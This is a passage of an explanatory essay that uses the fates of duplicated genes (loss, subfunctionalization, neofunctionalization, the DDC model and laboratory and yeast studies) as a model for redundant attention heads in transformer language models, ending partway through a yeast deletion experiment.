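# Duplicate gene fates as a model for redundant attention heads during training and pruning

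## Duplicate genes and attention heads: the basic concepts

Gene duplication copies a stretch of DNA, leaving a genome with two versions of a gene where it had one. Biologists regard it as the main source of new genes, but in most cases mutations disable one of the two copies and the genome returns to a single working gene. Some pairs survive, either because the copies divide the original function between them or because one of them acquires a new function. Geneticists call two genes related by duplication paralogs, or duplicate genes.

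Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, also contain parts that look spare. They process text with many small units called attention heads, and researchers can often delete a good share of these with little loss of performance. Some heads contribute more to the output after another is removed. The resemblance suggests that, during training, surplus heads might follow the same paths as surplus genes, perhaps for the same reasons. Testing that idea requires a little genetics, a basic understanding of what a head computes, and care with the word "redundant", which researchers use in several senses.

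### Genes and their copies

A gene has a coding region, which encodes a protein, and regulatory elements, which are usually stretches of DNA outside the coding region. Other proteins bind to these elements and switch the gene on or off in a particular tissue or at a particular stage of growth. One gene can have many regulatory elements, so a mutation can remove one of its functions and leave the others intact. *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) gives the fruit fly gene *cut* as an example. A region of 120,000 DNA letters in front of the gene drives its activity in different tissues, and mutations there fall into five classes with different effects.

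Gene copies arise on two scales. On the small scale, repeated sequences sometimes misalign when chromosomes exchange DNA, leaving one chromosome with an extra copy of the genes between the repeats. Cells also occasionally turn a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and insert it elsewhere in the genome. These RNA-derived copies typically lack regulatory elements when inserted, so biologists long expected them to stop functioning almost at once, as Baker and Woollard (2022) recount in *The road less travelled?*

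A failure of cell division can double the whole genome, as happened in an ancestor of the zebrafish about 350 million years ago. Tasnim, Wahlquist and Hill (2024), in *Zebrafish*, report that about 5,300 of the fish's 26,206 genes have duplicates, from this and smaller events. Doubling copies the regulatory elements along with everything else, so the two copies of a gene start with identical patterns of activity. *Evolution of the Muscarinic Acetylcholine Receptors in Vertebrates* makes this point about one family of such pairs.

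From then on, chance and selection determine the outcome. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and those that destroy a function (null mutations) are far more common than those that create one. Each new variant starts in a single individual. If it doesn't affect survival or reproduction, its share of the population rises and falls by chance, because some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others. This process, called genetic drift, occasionally brings a neutral variant to fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. Harmful variants die out through purifying selection because their carriers leave fewer offspring. A new duplicate must survive the same drift and selection to have any evolutionary future. The 2004 primer *Gene Duplication* cites an estimate that about one gene in a hundred gains a copy that reaches fixation every million years.

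Purifying selection keeps a gene in working order. Birchler and Yang (2022), in *The multiple fates of gene duplications*, give the example of cave fish, which have lost their eyes because mutations that ruin an eye do no harm in the dark. Similarly, as long as one copy of a newly duplicated gene works, a null mutation in the other does no harm and can drift to fixation. Birchler and Yang explain that selection generally does not keep the second copy as insurance, because it could favour the spare only if the first copy regularly failed while remaining in the genome, so that having the spare affected survival.

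In mice and chickens, the gene *Engrailed-1* is active in the buds that grow into forelimbs and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. If it duplicated, the two copies could meet one of three classic fates. In loss (or nonfunctionalization), mutations disable one copy, which becomes a dead gene (a pseudogene) or disappears from the genome, while the other copy stays active in both tissues. In subfunctionalization, one copy loses its activity in the limb and the other loses its activity in the neurons, so the animal needs both. In neofunctionalization, one copy gains a function that the ancestral gene lacked, perhaps in a third tissue, while the other stays active in the limbs and neurons. Loss is the most common of the three, and the odds can be estimated with population-genetic models.

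Zebrafish have two copies of this gene, one active in the fin bud and the other in neurons. Force and colleagues inferred that the ancestral gene was active in both places and that each copy lost its activity in one of them. This looks like a textbook case of subfunctionalization, but they did not call it proven because the regulatory elements responsible had not been identified. Birchler (2024), in *When is it subfunctionalization and when is it not?*, warns more generally that a difference in activity between two copies does not establish that they have divided the ancestral gene's functions, and some such differences may have no consequences.

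### What a head computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads bring in information from earlier positions, followed by a feedforward block, which works on each position separately.

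A head's computation has two parts, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as follows, with $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. The query-key part assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, $i$:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

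Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned numbers and $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. The value-output part then uses a second learned matrix, $W_{OV}$, to compute what the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

At the last word of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a head might place nearly all its weight on "Mary" and add a vector that makes "Mary" a likelier next word. $W_{QK}$ determines the weight and $W_{OV}$ determines the vector, and either matrix could change while the other stayed the same. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot where a head reads from, but the vector it moves is a dense list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Two heads with matching attention plots may therefore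 still be doing different things.

The heads of one layer run in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to the stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(i)$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head contributed directly to any given logit. Indirect effects are harder to trace because later layers take the stream as input, and a normalization step before each block rescales it, so removing one head also changes what later heads compute. To measure the total effect, researchers use ablation, which means replacing a head's output with zeros or its average value and seeing how the model's predictions change. Much of this research relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with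 144 heads.

### How training sets the weights

Training begins with random initialization, which fills the matrices with small random numbers. The heads in a layer then have the same shape and connections but different weights. The weights are randomized because two heads in a layer with identical weights would ordinarily receive the same adjustments at every step and stay identical throughout training.

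The adjustments come from gradient descent. The model predicts the next token in a batch of real text, and a loss function $L$ scores the result, with a high loss when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Calculus supplies the gradient, which tells for every weight $w$ how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training then moves each weight a small step the other way, and repeats this with fresh text many thousands of times:

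$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A weight with no influence on the loss has a gradient of zero, so this rule does not change it.

Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In its simplest form the rule becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

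where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. For a weight that lowers the loss, the gradient can make good what the decay takes away. For a weight with no effect on the loss nothing opposes the shrinkage. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, such a weight loses half its size in about 23,000 steps.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

Loosely speaking, a part is redundant if removing it makes little difference. This may be because the part does nothing, because it does the same thing as another active part, or because it has little effect in normal conditions but takes over when another part fails.

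Genes provide examples of each. A pseudogene does nothing. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has two genes, *erd-2.1* and *erd-2.2*, whose proteins are 84% similar. Baker and Woollard report that a worm can lose either gene without obvious harm but dies if it loses both. Another pair in the same worm, *tbx-37* and *tbx-38*, helps lay out tissues in the early embryo. When researchers attached visible labels to these genes, each label appeared in the early embryo only after they knocked out the other gene, which implies that each gene becomes more active when its partner is missing.

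Two parts can also be "the same" in different senses. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, reserves "redundancy" for parts that are fully interchangeable and uses "degeneracy" for parts that differ but produce the same output in some respect. Unlike interchangeable parts, degenerate parts must behave differently in some situation. Two heads might both raise the score of "Mary" in one type of sentence but behave quite differently in another, and a test on the first type alone would not reveal the difference.

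Studies of attention heads add further definitions of redundancy, and counts of "redundant heads" based on different definitions are not comparable. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures the redundancy of a layer by how similar its heads are, and treats the effect of ablation as a separate quantity. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) defines redundant heads in two ways, as heads with negligible influence on the attention output and as heads whose information content hardly changes when image or text tokens are introduced.

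A toy model with two heads, A and B, illustrates the differences. There are two possible next tokens, one correct and one incorrect. The incorrect token's logit is 1, and the correct token's logit is the sum of A's and B's contributions to it. The table gives the probability of the correct token in each case.

| What B does | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
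| Nothing (A writes 5, B writes 0) | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| The same as A (each writes 5) | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Takes over (A writes 5; B writes 5 only if A is missing) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, removing either head alone lowers performance by less than two percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 73. Anyone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that both were dispensable, delete both, and break the model. In the bottom row, removing either head alone doesn't lower performance.

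The bottom row adapts a construction from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which the output is $q + (1-q)a$. Here $q$ is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is not, and $a$ is the activity of the backup, normally 1. The output is 1 if either part is present and 0 if neither is. The paper uses this construction to prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part under any measurement that examines parts one by one in the intact model. Similarly, removing B changes nothing in either the top or bottom row of the table, and only removing A distinguishes the two rows. Real backup heads, such as those in GPT-2 small, are less dormant than this.

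In the middle row, removing either head lowers the logit by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, so the effects add up and neither head looks redundant on that measure. The heads seem dispensable only because the probability is already close to its ceiling. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. When a group of 21 heads was ablated in one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped would not have flipped with the removal of any single head. Yet across the models in the study, single removals still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Without further qualification, "redundant" is safest used narrowly, to mean that removing the part has little effect on a stated measure when the rest of the model is intact.

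The natural next test is to remove both genes, and geneticists have a standard way to interpret the result. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, count two genes as redundant if deleting both lowers fitness below the product of the fitness values for the two single deletions. If each single deletion leaves fitness at 0.9, the prediction for the double deletion is 0.81, and a measured value clearly below that indicates redundancy. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, look for the same kind of excess loss in human cells. The test does not identify the mechanism. As Dean and colleagues acknowledge, two genes with very different biochemical jobs can pass it if those jobs are partly interchangeable for growth.

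Studies of language models even use opposite signs when they test for redundancy. Gong and colleagues, like the geneticists, look for joint damage that exceeds the sum of the single effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum, reasoning that the two parts overlap. But a chain gives that result as well. If head B only passes on what head A writes, and removing either one does 5 units of damage, removing both also does 5, which is less than the sum of 10. The pair counts as redundant by that formula, although neither head could do the job without the other.

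## Theory: what models predict for a duplicated gene

The modern theory of gene duplication begins with the geneticist Susumu Ohno's *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970). Ohno argued that a gene the organism depends on can hardly change, because purifying selection removes almost every mutation that alters its function. Duplication frees one copy from this constraint. While the other copy performs the old function, the spare can accumulate what Ohno called "forbidden mutations", and its protein may eventually gain a useful new function. *Strong evidence for the adaptive walk model of gene evolution* quotes Ohno's summary: "natural selection merely modified while redundancy created". Biologists often remember only this part of the book, but Hahn (2009), in *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates*, points out that Ohno gave equal weight to pairs in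 which both copies keep the old function and pairs that divide it.

A spare gene copy could not change freely if selection protected its old function, but without that protection a null mutation would probably destroy the copy before a useful mutation arose. Geneticists call this problem Ohno's dilemma, and *Molecular evolution accompanying functional divergence of duplicated genes* describes several models proposed to resolve it. For decades the debate was mostly about rates, but biologists have also begun to test Ohno's idea in the laboratory, as in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*.

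### How fast a spare copy should die

Let $u$ be the rate at which null mutations arise in one gene copy per generation. A population of $N$ individuals, each with two sets of chromosomes, carries $2N$ copies of any gene, so $2Nu$ new null mutations appear in that gene every generation. As long as its duplicate works, these mutations are neutral, and a neutral mutation that starts as one copy among $2N$ has a chance of $1/(2N)$ of drifting to fixation. Multiplying the two gives $u$, whatever the size of the population. Since either duplicate can be hit, the pair loses a member at rate $2u$, and the probability that one of them is dead after $t$ generations is about

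$$1 - e^{-2ut}$$

With $u = 10^{-6}$, 63% of pairs should have lost a copy after 500,000 generations and more than 99% after 2.5 million. According to Force and colleagues, the formula holds only if $Nu$ is below about 0.01. In larger populations, individuals with no working copy of either gene become common enough for selection against them to matter.

A useful mutation could rescue the spare if it reached fixation first. Bruce Walsh worked out the odds in 1995, and Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, give the result. Write $\rho$ for the number of useful mutations per null mutation, and $S = 4N_e s$ for the strength of selection, where $s$ is the fitness advantage and $N_e$ the effective population size (the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift). The probability of neofunctionalization is then

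$$P_{\text{neo}} = \frac{\rho S}{\rho S + 1 - e^{-S}}$$

Suppose there is one useful mutation for every 10,000 null ones, and it raises fitness by 1%. In a population of 2,500, $S$ is 100 and the spare acquires the new function about 1% of the time. In a population of 250,000, $S$ is 10,000 and the chance rises to 50%, though this figure is rough because null mutations are no longer strictly neutral in a population that large. Still, the formula shows that Ohno's scenario needs useful mutations that are not too rare and a population in which selection is efficient enough to spread them.

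### Too many survivors

Species whose genomes doubled long ago can be used to test these predictions, because the doubling duplicated every gene at once. Force and colleagues collected the retention figures available in 1999. Fish lineages with doubled genomes had kept 30–75% of their duplicate pairs for 50 to 100 million years. The frog *Xenopus laevis* had kept about half for 30 million years, and maize had kept 72% for 11 million.

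Maize is an annual plant, so 11 million years is roughly 11 million generations. Even with $u = 10^{-7}$, ten times lower than in the example above, the classical formula predicts that only 11% of pairs stay intact. For 72% to stay intact, $u$ would have to be about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

Slow decay does not explain the surviving pairs well either. In *Xenopus*, the pattern of DNA changes suggested purifying selection on both copies, and fish populations contained few of the null variants expected if the pairs were still decaying. Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of the survivors had acquired new functions. They also doubted that the pairs survived because the organism needed a double dose, since most of these genes had lost a copy in some related species.

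Some of the retention estimates should be discounted. Force and colleagues warned that the highest values in fish and plants might come from genomes that had not finished returning to ordinary inheritance, in which the duplicated chromosomes no longer pair with each other. Ten years later, Hahn put long-term retention after genome doubling at 10–30%, which is much lower but still too high for a process that should leave almost no duplicates.

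### Preservation by damage

Force and colleagues traced the failure to an assumption that a gene has one function, which it either performs or doesn't, whereas a gene like *cut* can lose one function and keep the rest. Their alternative, the duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) model, doesn't require any useful mutations.

Suppose a gene has $z$ subfunctions, such as activity in $z$ different tissues. Each subfunction has its own regulatory element, which mutations destroy at rate $u_r$. Mutations in the coding region disable the whole gene and occur at rate $u_c$. The organism needs every subfunction but can get each from either duplicate. Harmless mutations reach fixation at the rate they arise, as before.

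Take the first mutation to reach fixation. If it hits the coding region, that copy is dead and the story is over. If it hits a regulatory element, the copy is damaged but alive. The pair therefore survives this event with probability

$$\frac{z u_r}{u_c + z u_r}$$

Call the damaged copy A and the intact one B. B is now the only source of the subfunction that A lost, so selection removes any mutation that destroys B's coding region or that particular element. B can still afford to lose any of the other $z-1$ elements, at a total rate of $(z-1)u_r$. A can lose its coding region or any of its remaining elements, at a total rate of $u_c + (z-1)u_r$. The chance that the second fixed mutation falls on B is thus

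$$\frac{(z-1)u_r}{u_c + 2(z-1)u_r}$$

If it does, each copy performs a subfunction that the other lacks, and neither can be lost. With two subfunctions this is the only route to preservation, and multiplying the two probabilities gives

$$P = \frac{2u_r}{u_c + 2u_r} \times \frac{u_r}{u_c + 2u_r} = 2\left(\frac{u_r}{2u_r + u_c}\right)^2$$

When the two rates are equal, $P$ is 2/9, or 0.222. When $u_r$ is a tenth of $u_c$, it is only 0.014.

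With more subfunctions there are more routes, because A can lose two or three elements before B loses one. Each extra loss on A multiplies in another factor of the same form, with one fewer element left to lose. Adding up all the routes gives

$$P = \frac{z u_r}{u_c + z u_r}\sum_{i=2}^{z}\;\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\frac{(z-j)u_r}{u_c + 2(z-j)u_r}$$

For $z = 3$ and equal rates, the pair survives the first event with probability 3/4. B is hit next with probability 2/5, which contributes 0.30. A can instead be hit again with probability 2/5, followed by B with probability 1/3, which contributes another 0.10, for a total of 0.40. The same calculation for $z = 4$ gives 0.343 + 0.137 + 0.046, about 0.53. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the two quantities.

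| Subfunctions | $u_r = 0.1\,u_c$ | $u_r = 0.3\,u_c$ | $u_r = u_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.153 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.232 | 0.526 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.302 | 0.614 |

*Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings* (2023) gives a simpler rule, in which the probability scales as $1 - 0.5^{f-1}$ for a gene with $f$ functions. The formula above reduces to this rule when $u_c$ is zero, so the rule gives an upper limit, which applies to genes whose coding regions never break.

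Much of the dispute about DDC is over which column of the table is realistic. Ward and Durrett (2004), in *Subfunctionalization*, note that regulatory sequences are small compared with genes, which would favour the left-hand column and make preservation rare. Force and colleagues thought the size and complexity of many regulatory regions suggested the opposite. They also said that this version of the model fails if mutations that destroy single subfunctions turn out to be too rare relative to coding-region nulls. The total rate $zu_r$ has to be roughly four times $u_c$ before more than half of all pairs survive, though retention of 10–30% is much easier to reach.

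The model also predicts that when a genome doubles again, fewer of the pairs that survived the first doubling by splitting their work should survive in duplicate, because each gene now has fewer subfunctions. Force and colleagues checked this against the *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail in animal embryos. After three successive doublings, 79%, 64% and 29% of the pairs survived, in line with the model, although this is a single gene family. A rival hypothesis is that some genes are inherently easier to keep in duplicate, so survivors of one doubling should do well in the next. *Models for the retention of duplicate genes* reports that a test in Atlantic salmon did not support this hypothesis.

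DDC treats subfunctions as independent, but real genes regulate one another. MacCarthy and Bergman (2007), in *The limits of subfunctionalization*, simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of 10 genes that had just doubled to 20. Mutations added or deleted regulatory links, and an individual survived only if its genes switched on and off in exactly the ancestral sequence. At first the duplicates divided their inputs between them, as DDC predicts. Over 10,000 generations, the proportion of pairs with divided inputs peaked and then fell, while more and more genes acquired regulatory inputs that their ancestors had lacked.

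MacCarthy and Bergman call these new inputs neofunctionalization, a looser use of the word than Ohno's, because the network's output never changed. Inferring function from wiring is risky because a network can often produce the same behaviour in many ways. Drift can move a pair from a neat division of inputs to an arrangement that looks new, even though no new function has evolved. In the simulations, pairs that were active at complementary times were also no more common in networks under selection than in networks evolving without it.

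### Why population size matters

The DDC derivation follows one mutation at a time, which is reasonable when each mutation is fixed or lost before the next arrives. In a large population many variants coexist, and Ward and Durrett showed that this changes the outcome. With two subfunctions and a small population, their simulations matched the DDC probability of subfunctionalization, 2/9. That probability fell exponentially towards zero once population size times mutation rate became large.

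The reason is easiest to see for duplicates that sit close together on a chromosome, in organisms with a single set of chromosomes. An individual that has completely lost one duplicate depends on one coding region and two regulatory elements, so new mutations kill its offspring at rate $u_c + 2u_r$. A subfunctionalized individual depends on two coding regions and two regulatory elements, so its rate is $2u_c + 2u_r$. Both function equally well, but the subfunctionalized lineage shrinks by an extra fraction $u_c$ every generation. Drift overwhelms this tiny disadvantage in a small population, but in a large one the disadvantage decides the outcome, and the pair ends with one complete gene and one nonfunctional one.

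To save computing time, Ward and Durrett used a mutation rate of $10^{-4}$, about ten times the realistic value, and shrank their populations to match. On that scale, humans correspond to a population of about 1,000 and fruit flies to about 100,000. For the human population size, their fitted curves give a probability of subfunctionalization by drift between roughly 8% and 23%, depending on whether the duplicates are linked and whether the organism has one or two sets of chromosomes. For fruit flies, the probability is almost zero.

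Neofunctionalization is more likely in larger populations, because they produce more useful mutations and lose fewer of them to drift. This is why Walsh's formula gave it a 1% chance in a population of 2,500 and a 50% chance in a population of 250,000. Force and colleagues therefore expected division of labour to predominate in species with small populations and new functions to be more common in species with large ones. *Genome evolution in an endangered freshwater mussel* (2025) reports that duplicates in a mussel of the genus *Elliptio* fit the predictions for small populations, including a lower share of adaptive duplications.

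### Routes that depend on selection

New duplicates often affect their carrier's fitness, although Ohno's scenario and DDC both assume that they don't. Expressing an extra gene takes energy and can upset the proportions of different proteins, and *Copy-number changes in evolution* cites measured fitness reductions of 3–16% for duplications in the bacterium *Salmonella*. Selection would normally eliminate a duplicate that harmful long before it could degenerate or diverge, unless it also brought some benefit.

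The simplest benefit of a duplicate gene is that the cell can make more of the same product. Cells need enormous amounts of ribosomal RNA, a component of the machinery that makes proteins, and their genomes contain many copies of the genes for it. Human populations with starch-rich diets have, on average, more copies of the gene for salivary amylase, a starch-digesting enzyme, and make more of it. In such cases selection favours the duplication from the start and then preserves both copies because both are in use. Hahn notes that these pairs should stay nearly identical in sequence. The copies are still not redundant, because losing either would reduce the amount of product.

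Selection can also preserve the relative amounts of different proteins. Many proteins work in complexes, and a surplus of one component leaves sticky surfaces exposed that can bind to the wrong partners. When the whole genome doubles, all the components double together, so losing one gene afterwards upsets the balance. *Dosage balance acts as a time-dependent selective barrier to subfunctionalization* adds this effect to a DDC model. At first, fewer pairs divide their functions than in the plain model, because selection acts against the partial losses that DDC requires. Later, the model with dosage balance ends up with more subfunctionalized pairs, plausibly because selection for balance preserves both copies long enough for complementary damage to occur. When a single gene duplicates without its partners, the extra copy itself creates the imbalance, so selection for balance favors losing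 it.

A third possibility is that the ancestral gene was a poor compromise. If one protein does two jobs and every improvement in one makes the other worse, selection cannot optimize both. Duplication removes the conflict by letting each copy specialize, which geneticists call escape from adaptive conflict. One example comes from the genes yeast uses to feed on the sugar galactose. In the ancestral arrangement, a single gene encodes a protein that both detects galactose, switching on the pathway, and helps process it as an enzyme. Brewer's yeast has a separate gene for each job. As in DDC, each copy ends up with one job, but useful mutations drive the separation and each copy does its job better than the ancestor did, whereas DDC only divides the ancestor's work between the copies.

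The model of innovation, amplification and divergence addresses Ohno's dilemma by placing the new function before the duplication, so the extra copy never has to survive as an unused spare. *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification* describes the steps. A protein has a weak side activity that becomes valuable when the environment changes. Extra copies of the gene then help because they supply more of that activity. The copies multiply, usually along with tens or hundreds of neighbouring genes, until the burden of making unneeded proteins cancels the benefit. Mutations in the many copies then produce a range of variants on which selection can act. Once one of them performs the new job well, the array shrinks to two genes, one for each job.

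Different processes can leave duplicated genes in the same end state, so observing the end state seldom identifies the process. This is the central point of Hahn's review, and he adds that even how we classify the end state depends on what we count as a function. For example, humans have different haemoglobin genes for the fetus and the adult, whose proteins bind oxygen with different strength. One biologist may see a single function, carrying oxygen, divided between two stages of life, while another may see a new function in each. Hahn concluded in 2009 that there was no convincing evidence that any one outcome or mechanism predominated.

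### Whether redundancy can last

In all these models the duplicates either diverge or are both needed for their combined output. It is harder to explain how two genes that can fully replace each other could persist. Krakauer and Nowak review the conditions under which this can happen. In the simplest case, the two duplicates are equally good. If they mutate at the same rate, drift eventually silences one of them, and if one mutates more often, selection eliminates that one.

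Protection against mutation does little to preserve a duplicated gene, because the advantage of a backup copy is only about as large as the mutation rate. Hahn considers selection of this strength too weak to have preserved many duplicates. In principle, it can preserve them if population size times mutation rate is well above one, but below that level drift outweighs selection and redundancy decays.

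Krakauer and Nowak show that a redundant pair of genes is stable when the less effective gene also has the lower mutation rate. The lower mutation rate offsets the weaker performance, so neither gene displaces the other. Krakauer and Nowak describe almost all models of lasting redundancy as requiring some such *symmetry breaking* between the genes.

Errors that occur during an individual's development provide a stronger reason to keep a spare. Suppose a gene that is intact in the DNA nonetheless fails to do its job in a fraction $d$ of individuals. A duplicate that covers for such failures is useful in every generation, and selection can maintain it if $d$ exceeds the mutation rate $u$. This is Birchler and Yang's condition for insurance in quantitative form. The argument extends to $n$ genes. The last one matters only when the other $n-1$ have all failed, which happens with probability $d^{\,n-1}$,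 and this has to exceed the rate at which mutation destroys it. Solving $d^{\,n-1} > u$ for $n$ gives

$$n < 1 + \frac{\ln u}{\ln d}$$

With a mutation rate of one in ten million and a failure rate of one in a hundred, the limit is 4.5, so selection could maintain up to four interchangeable genes.

Redundancy can also persist as a by-product of selection for another function. Suppose gene B has an essential function of its own and can also perform gene A's, though less well. Selection preserves B for its own function, which also preserves its ability to replace A. The overlap lasts only if mutations destroy that ability less often than they disable A. Force and colleagues describe a similar effect when two regulatory elements share a stretch of DNA. A mutation that removed the redundant activity would also remove an essential one, so selection acts against it. They suggest this as an explanation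 for the mouse genes *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1*, which have separate roles in the hindbrain but overlap elsewhere in the embryo.

Many overlaps probably remain only because mutation has not yet removed them. In the DDC model, once each copy has one indispensable subfunction, both copies are preserved, but the subfunctions they still share continue to decay at rate $2u_r$ each. If $u_r$ is $10^{-7}$ per year, half of them are still shared after 3.5 million years. A geneticist who deleted one gene at that stage would find that the other still performed some of its functions, although selection was not maintaining this redundancy.

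## Laboratory experiments and genome surveys of duplicated genes

To test these models, geneticists can duplicate a gene in the laboratory and follow both copies from the start, though only for a short time. They can also survey living species for pairs that are hundreds of millions of years old, but they see only the pairs that survived. The experiments mostly show copies losing their function, while the surveys mostly show pairs that have split the original gene's functions.

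### Following a duplicate from the start

If Ohno was right, a cell with two copies of a gene should tolerate more mutations than a cell with one. Its genes should then become more varied, and new traits should evolve faster. Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues tested all three predictions in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, using *E. coli* and a gene for a fluorescent protein that can glow both blue and green. They started with a version that was about equally bright in the two colours.

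The researchers put the gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. One plasmid had two working copies. The control plasmid also had two copies, so it was the same size, but three altered amino acids kept one copy's protein from glowing from the start. Cells with two working copies glowed about 1.5 times as brightly as the controls.

Each round began with a copying reaction that introduced random mutations, about two amino-acid changes per gene. The team then moved the mutated genes into fresh plasmids, put these into bacteria and sorted the cells by machine, keeping the brightest 60% in the first round, 1% in the second and 0.01% in each of the last three. The team used six selection regimes: for green, for blue, for both, for green and against blue, for blue and against green, and no selection on colour. Each regime had three replicates for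 each plasmid, giving 36 runs of five rounds. Every population had more than 10,000 members, so drift had little influence.

The second copy did protect against mutation. In the populations selected for green, the first round of mutagenesis abolished fluorescence in 73.7% of the single-copy variants and 59% of the double-copy variants. The double-copy figure is roughly what chance predicts, since two copies that each fail independently with probability 0.74 both fail with probability $0.74^2$, or 0.55. After the second round, 18.4% of single-copy variants and 36% of double-copy variants still fluoresced. The difference disappeared from the third round on.

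It probably disappeared because the spare copies were losing their function. Each copy had its own chemical switch, so the team could turn on one at a time and check whether it still worked. They tested about 300 variants from each round. After the first round, 38% of the cells had a copy that no longer worked, and after the fourth round 81% did.

While the protection lasted, purifying selection was weaker, as Ohno expected. After one round, genes in the double-copy populations carried an average of 0.83 mutations that changed an amino acid, compared with 0.46 in the single-copy populations. Useful combinations of mutations also appeared sooner. One passed a frequency of 1% in the third round with two copies and in the fourth round with one.

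Yet green fluorescence did not evolve faster in the double-copy populations. Their cells were brighter throughout, but they had started brighter. The single-copy populations had gained more brightness over their ancestors than the double-copy populations did after rounds one, two and five, and the gains did not differ significantly after rounds three and four.

Mihajlovic and colleagues also looked for specialization in cells that still had two working copies and did not find it. Mutations that improved green fluorescence weakened blue, so selection for both colours might have led one copy to specialize in green and the other in blue, as in escape from adaptive conflict.

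### What the experiment leaves open

In earlier laboratory studies, cells often gained or lost copies of the duplicated gene, which made it hard to tell whether duplication had any benefit beyond extra protein. Mihajlovic and colleagues fixed the number at two by placing the copies in opposite directions, so that recombination could not add or remove any. This design, together with the comparison of each population to its own ancestor, rules out a change in copy number as an explanation for the results.

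Fixing the number of gene copies also prevented evolution by innovation, amplification and divergence, which requires extra copies to accumulate temporarily. In a *Synthetic Biology* commentary on the experiment, Tomanek (2024) argues that such a temporary increase could overcome the dilemma in nature. The single-copy and double-copy populations also grew separately, so brighter double-copy cells could not outcompete single-copy cells.

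The experimental design also largely prevented DDC. The team moved the genes into fresh plasmids every round, so the copies could not lose different regulatory elements.

Mutation was also far more intense than in nature. At the null mutation rate of $10^{-6}$ used earlier, a gene copy would take about 1.35 million generations to reach a 74% chance of being disabled. The experiment did that much damage in each round and followed it with a single episode of selection. In nature, a useful mutation would have had many generations to spread before the next null mutation arrived.

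The task may also have been too easy to reveal an advantage. Single amino-acid changes could make the protein greener, and they appeared in both kinds of population in the first round. Mihajlovic and colleagues suggest that a spare copy might help more with a trait that requires several mutations together.

A dead copy can sometimes do harm. Some proteins work in clusters, and a defective unit made by one gene can spoil a cluster that also contains good units made by its duplicate. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, cite a study of a four-unit protein in which about 6% of harmful mutations also disrupted the second copy. Selection removes such mutations and so helps to preserve both genes. But if 6% of null mutations could not spread, a pair would be expected to last only about 6% longer.

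### Deleting duplicates in yeast

The genome of an ancestor of brewer's yeast doubled about 100 million years ago, and 551 duplicate pairs from that event survive. *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) measured how much these paired genes still overlap in function.

Earlier studies had deleted both genes in each duplicate pair and found an unexpectedly large loss of fitness in about 30% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random pairs of genes. But this test can miss shared functions, because yeast may grow well with both duplicates deleted if other genes compensate. The overlap is then detectable only when one of those other genes fails too.

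Kuzmin and colleagues therefore added a third mutation. They chose 240 pairs that yeast can live without and made three strains for each, one lacking the first duplicate, one lacking the second and one lacking both. They crossed every strain with about 1,200 others, each with a defect in a different gene, and measured fitness by the size of the resulting colonies. In all, they examined 537,911 double mutants and 256,861 triple mutants.

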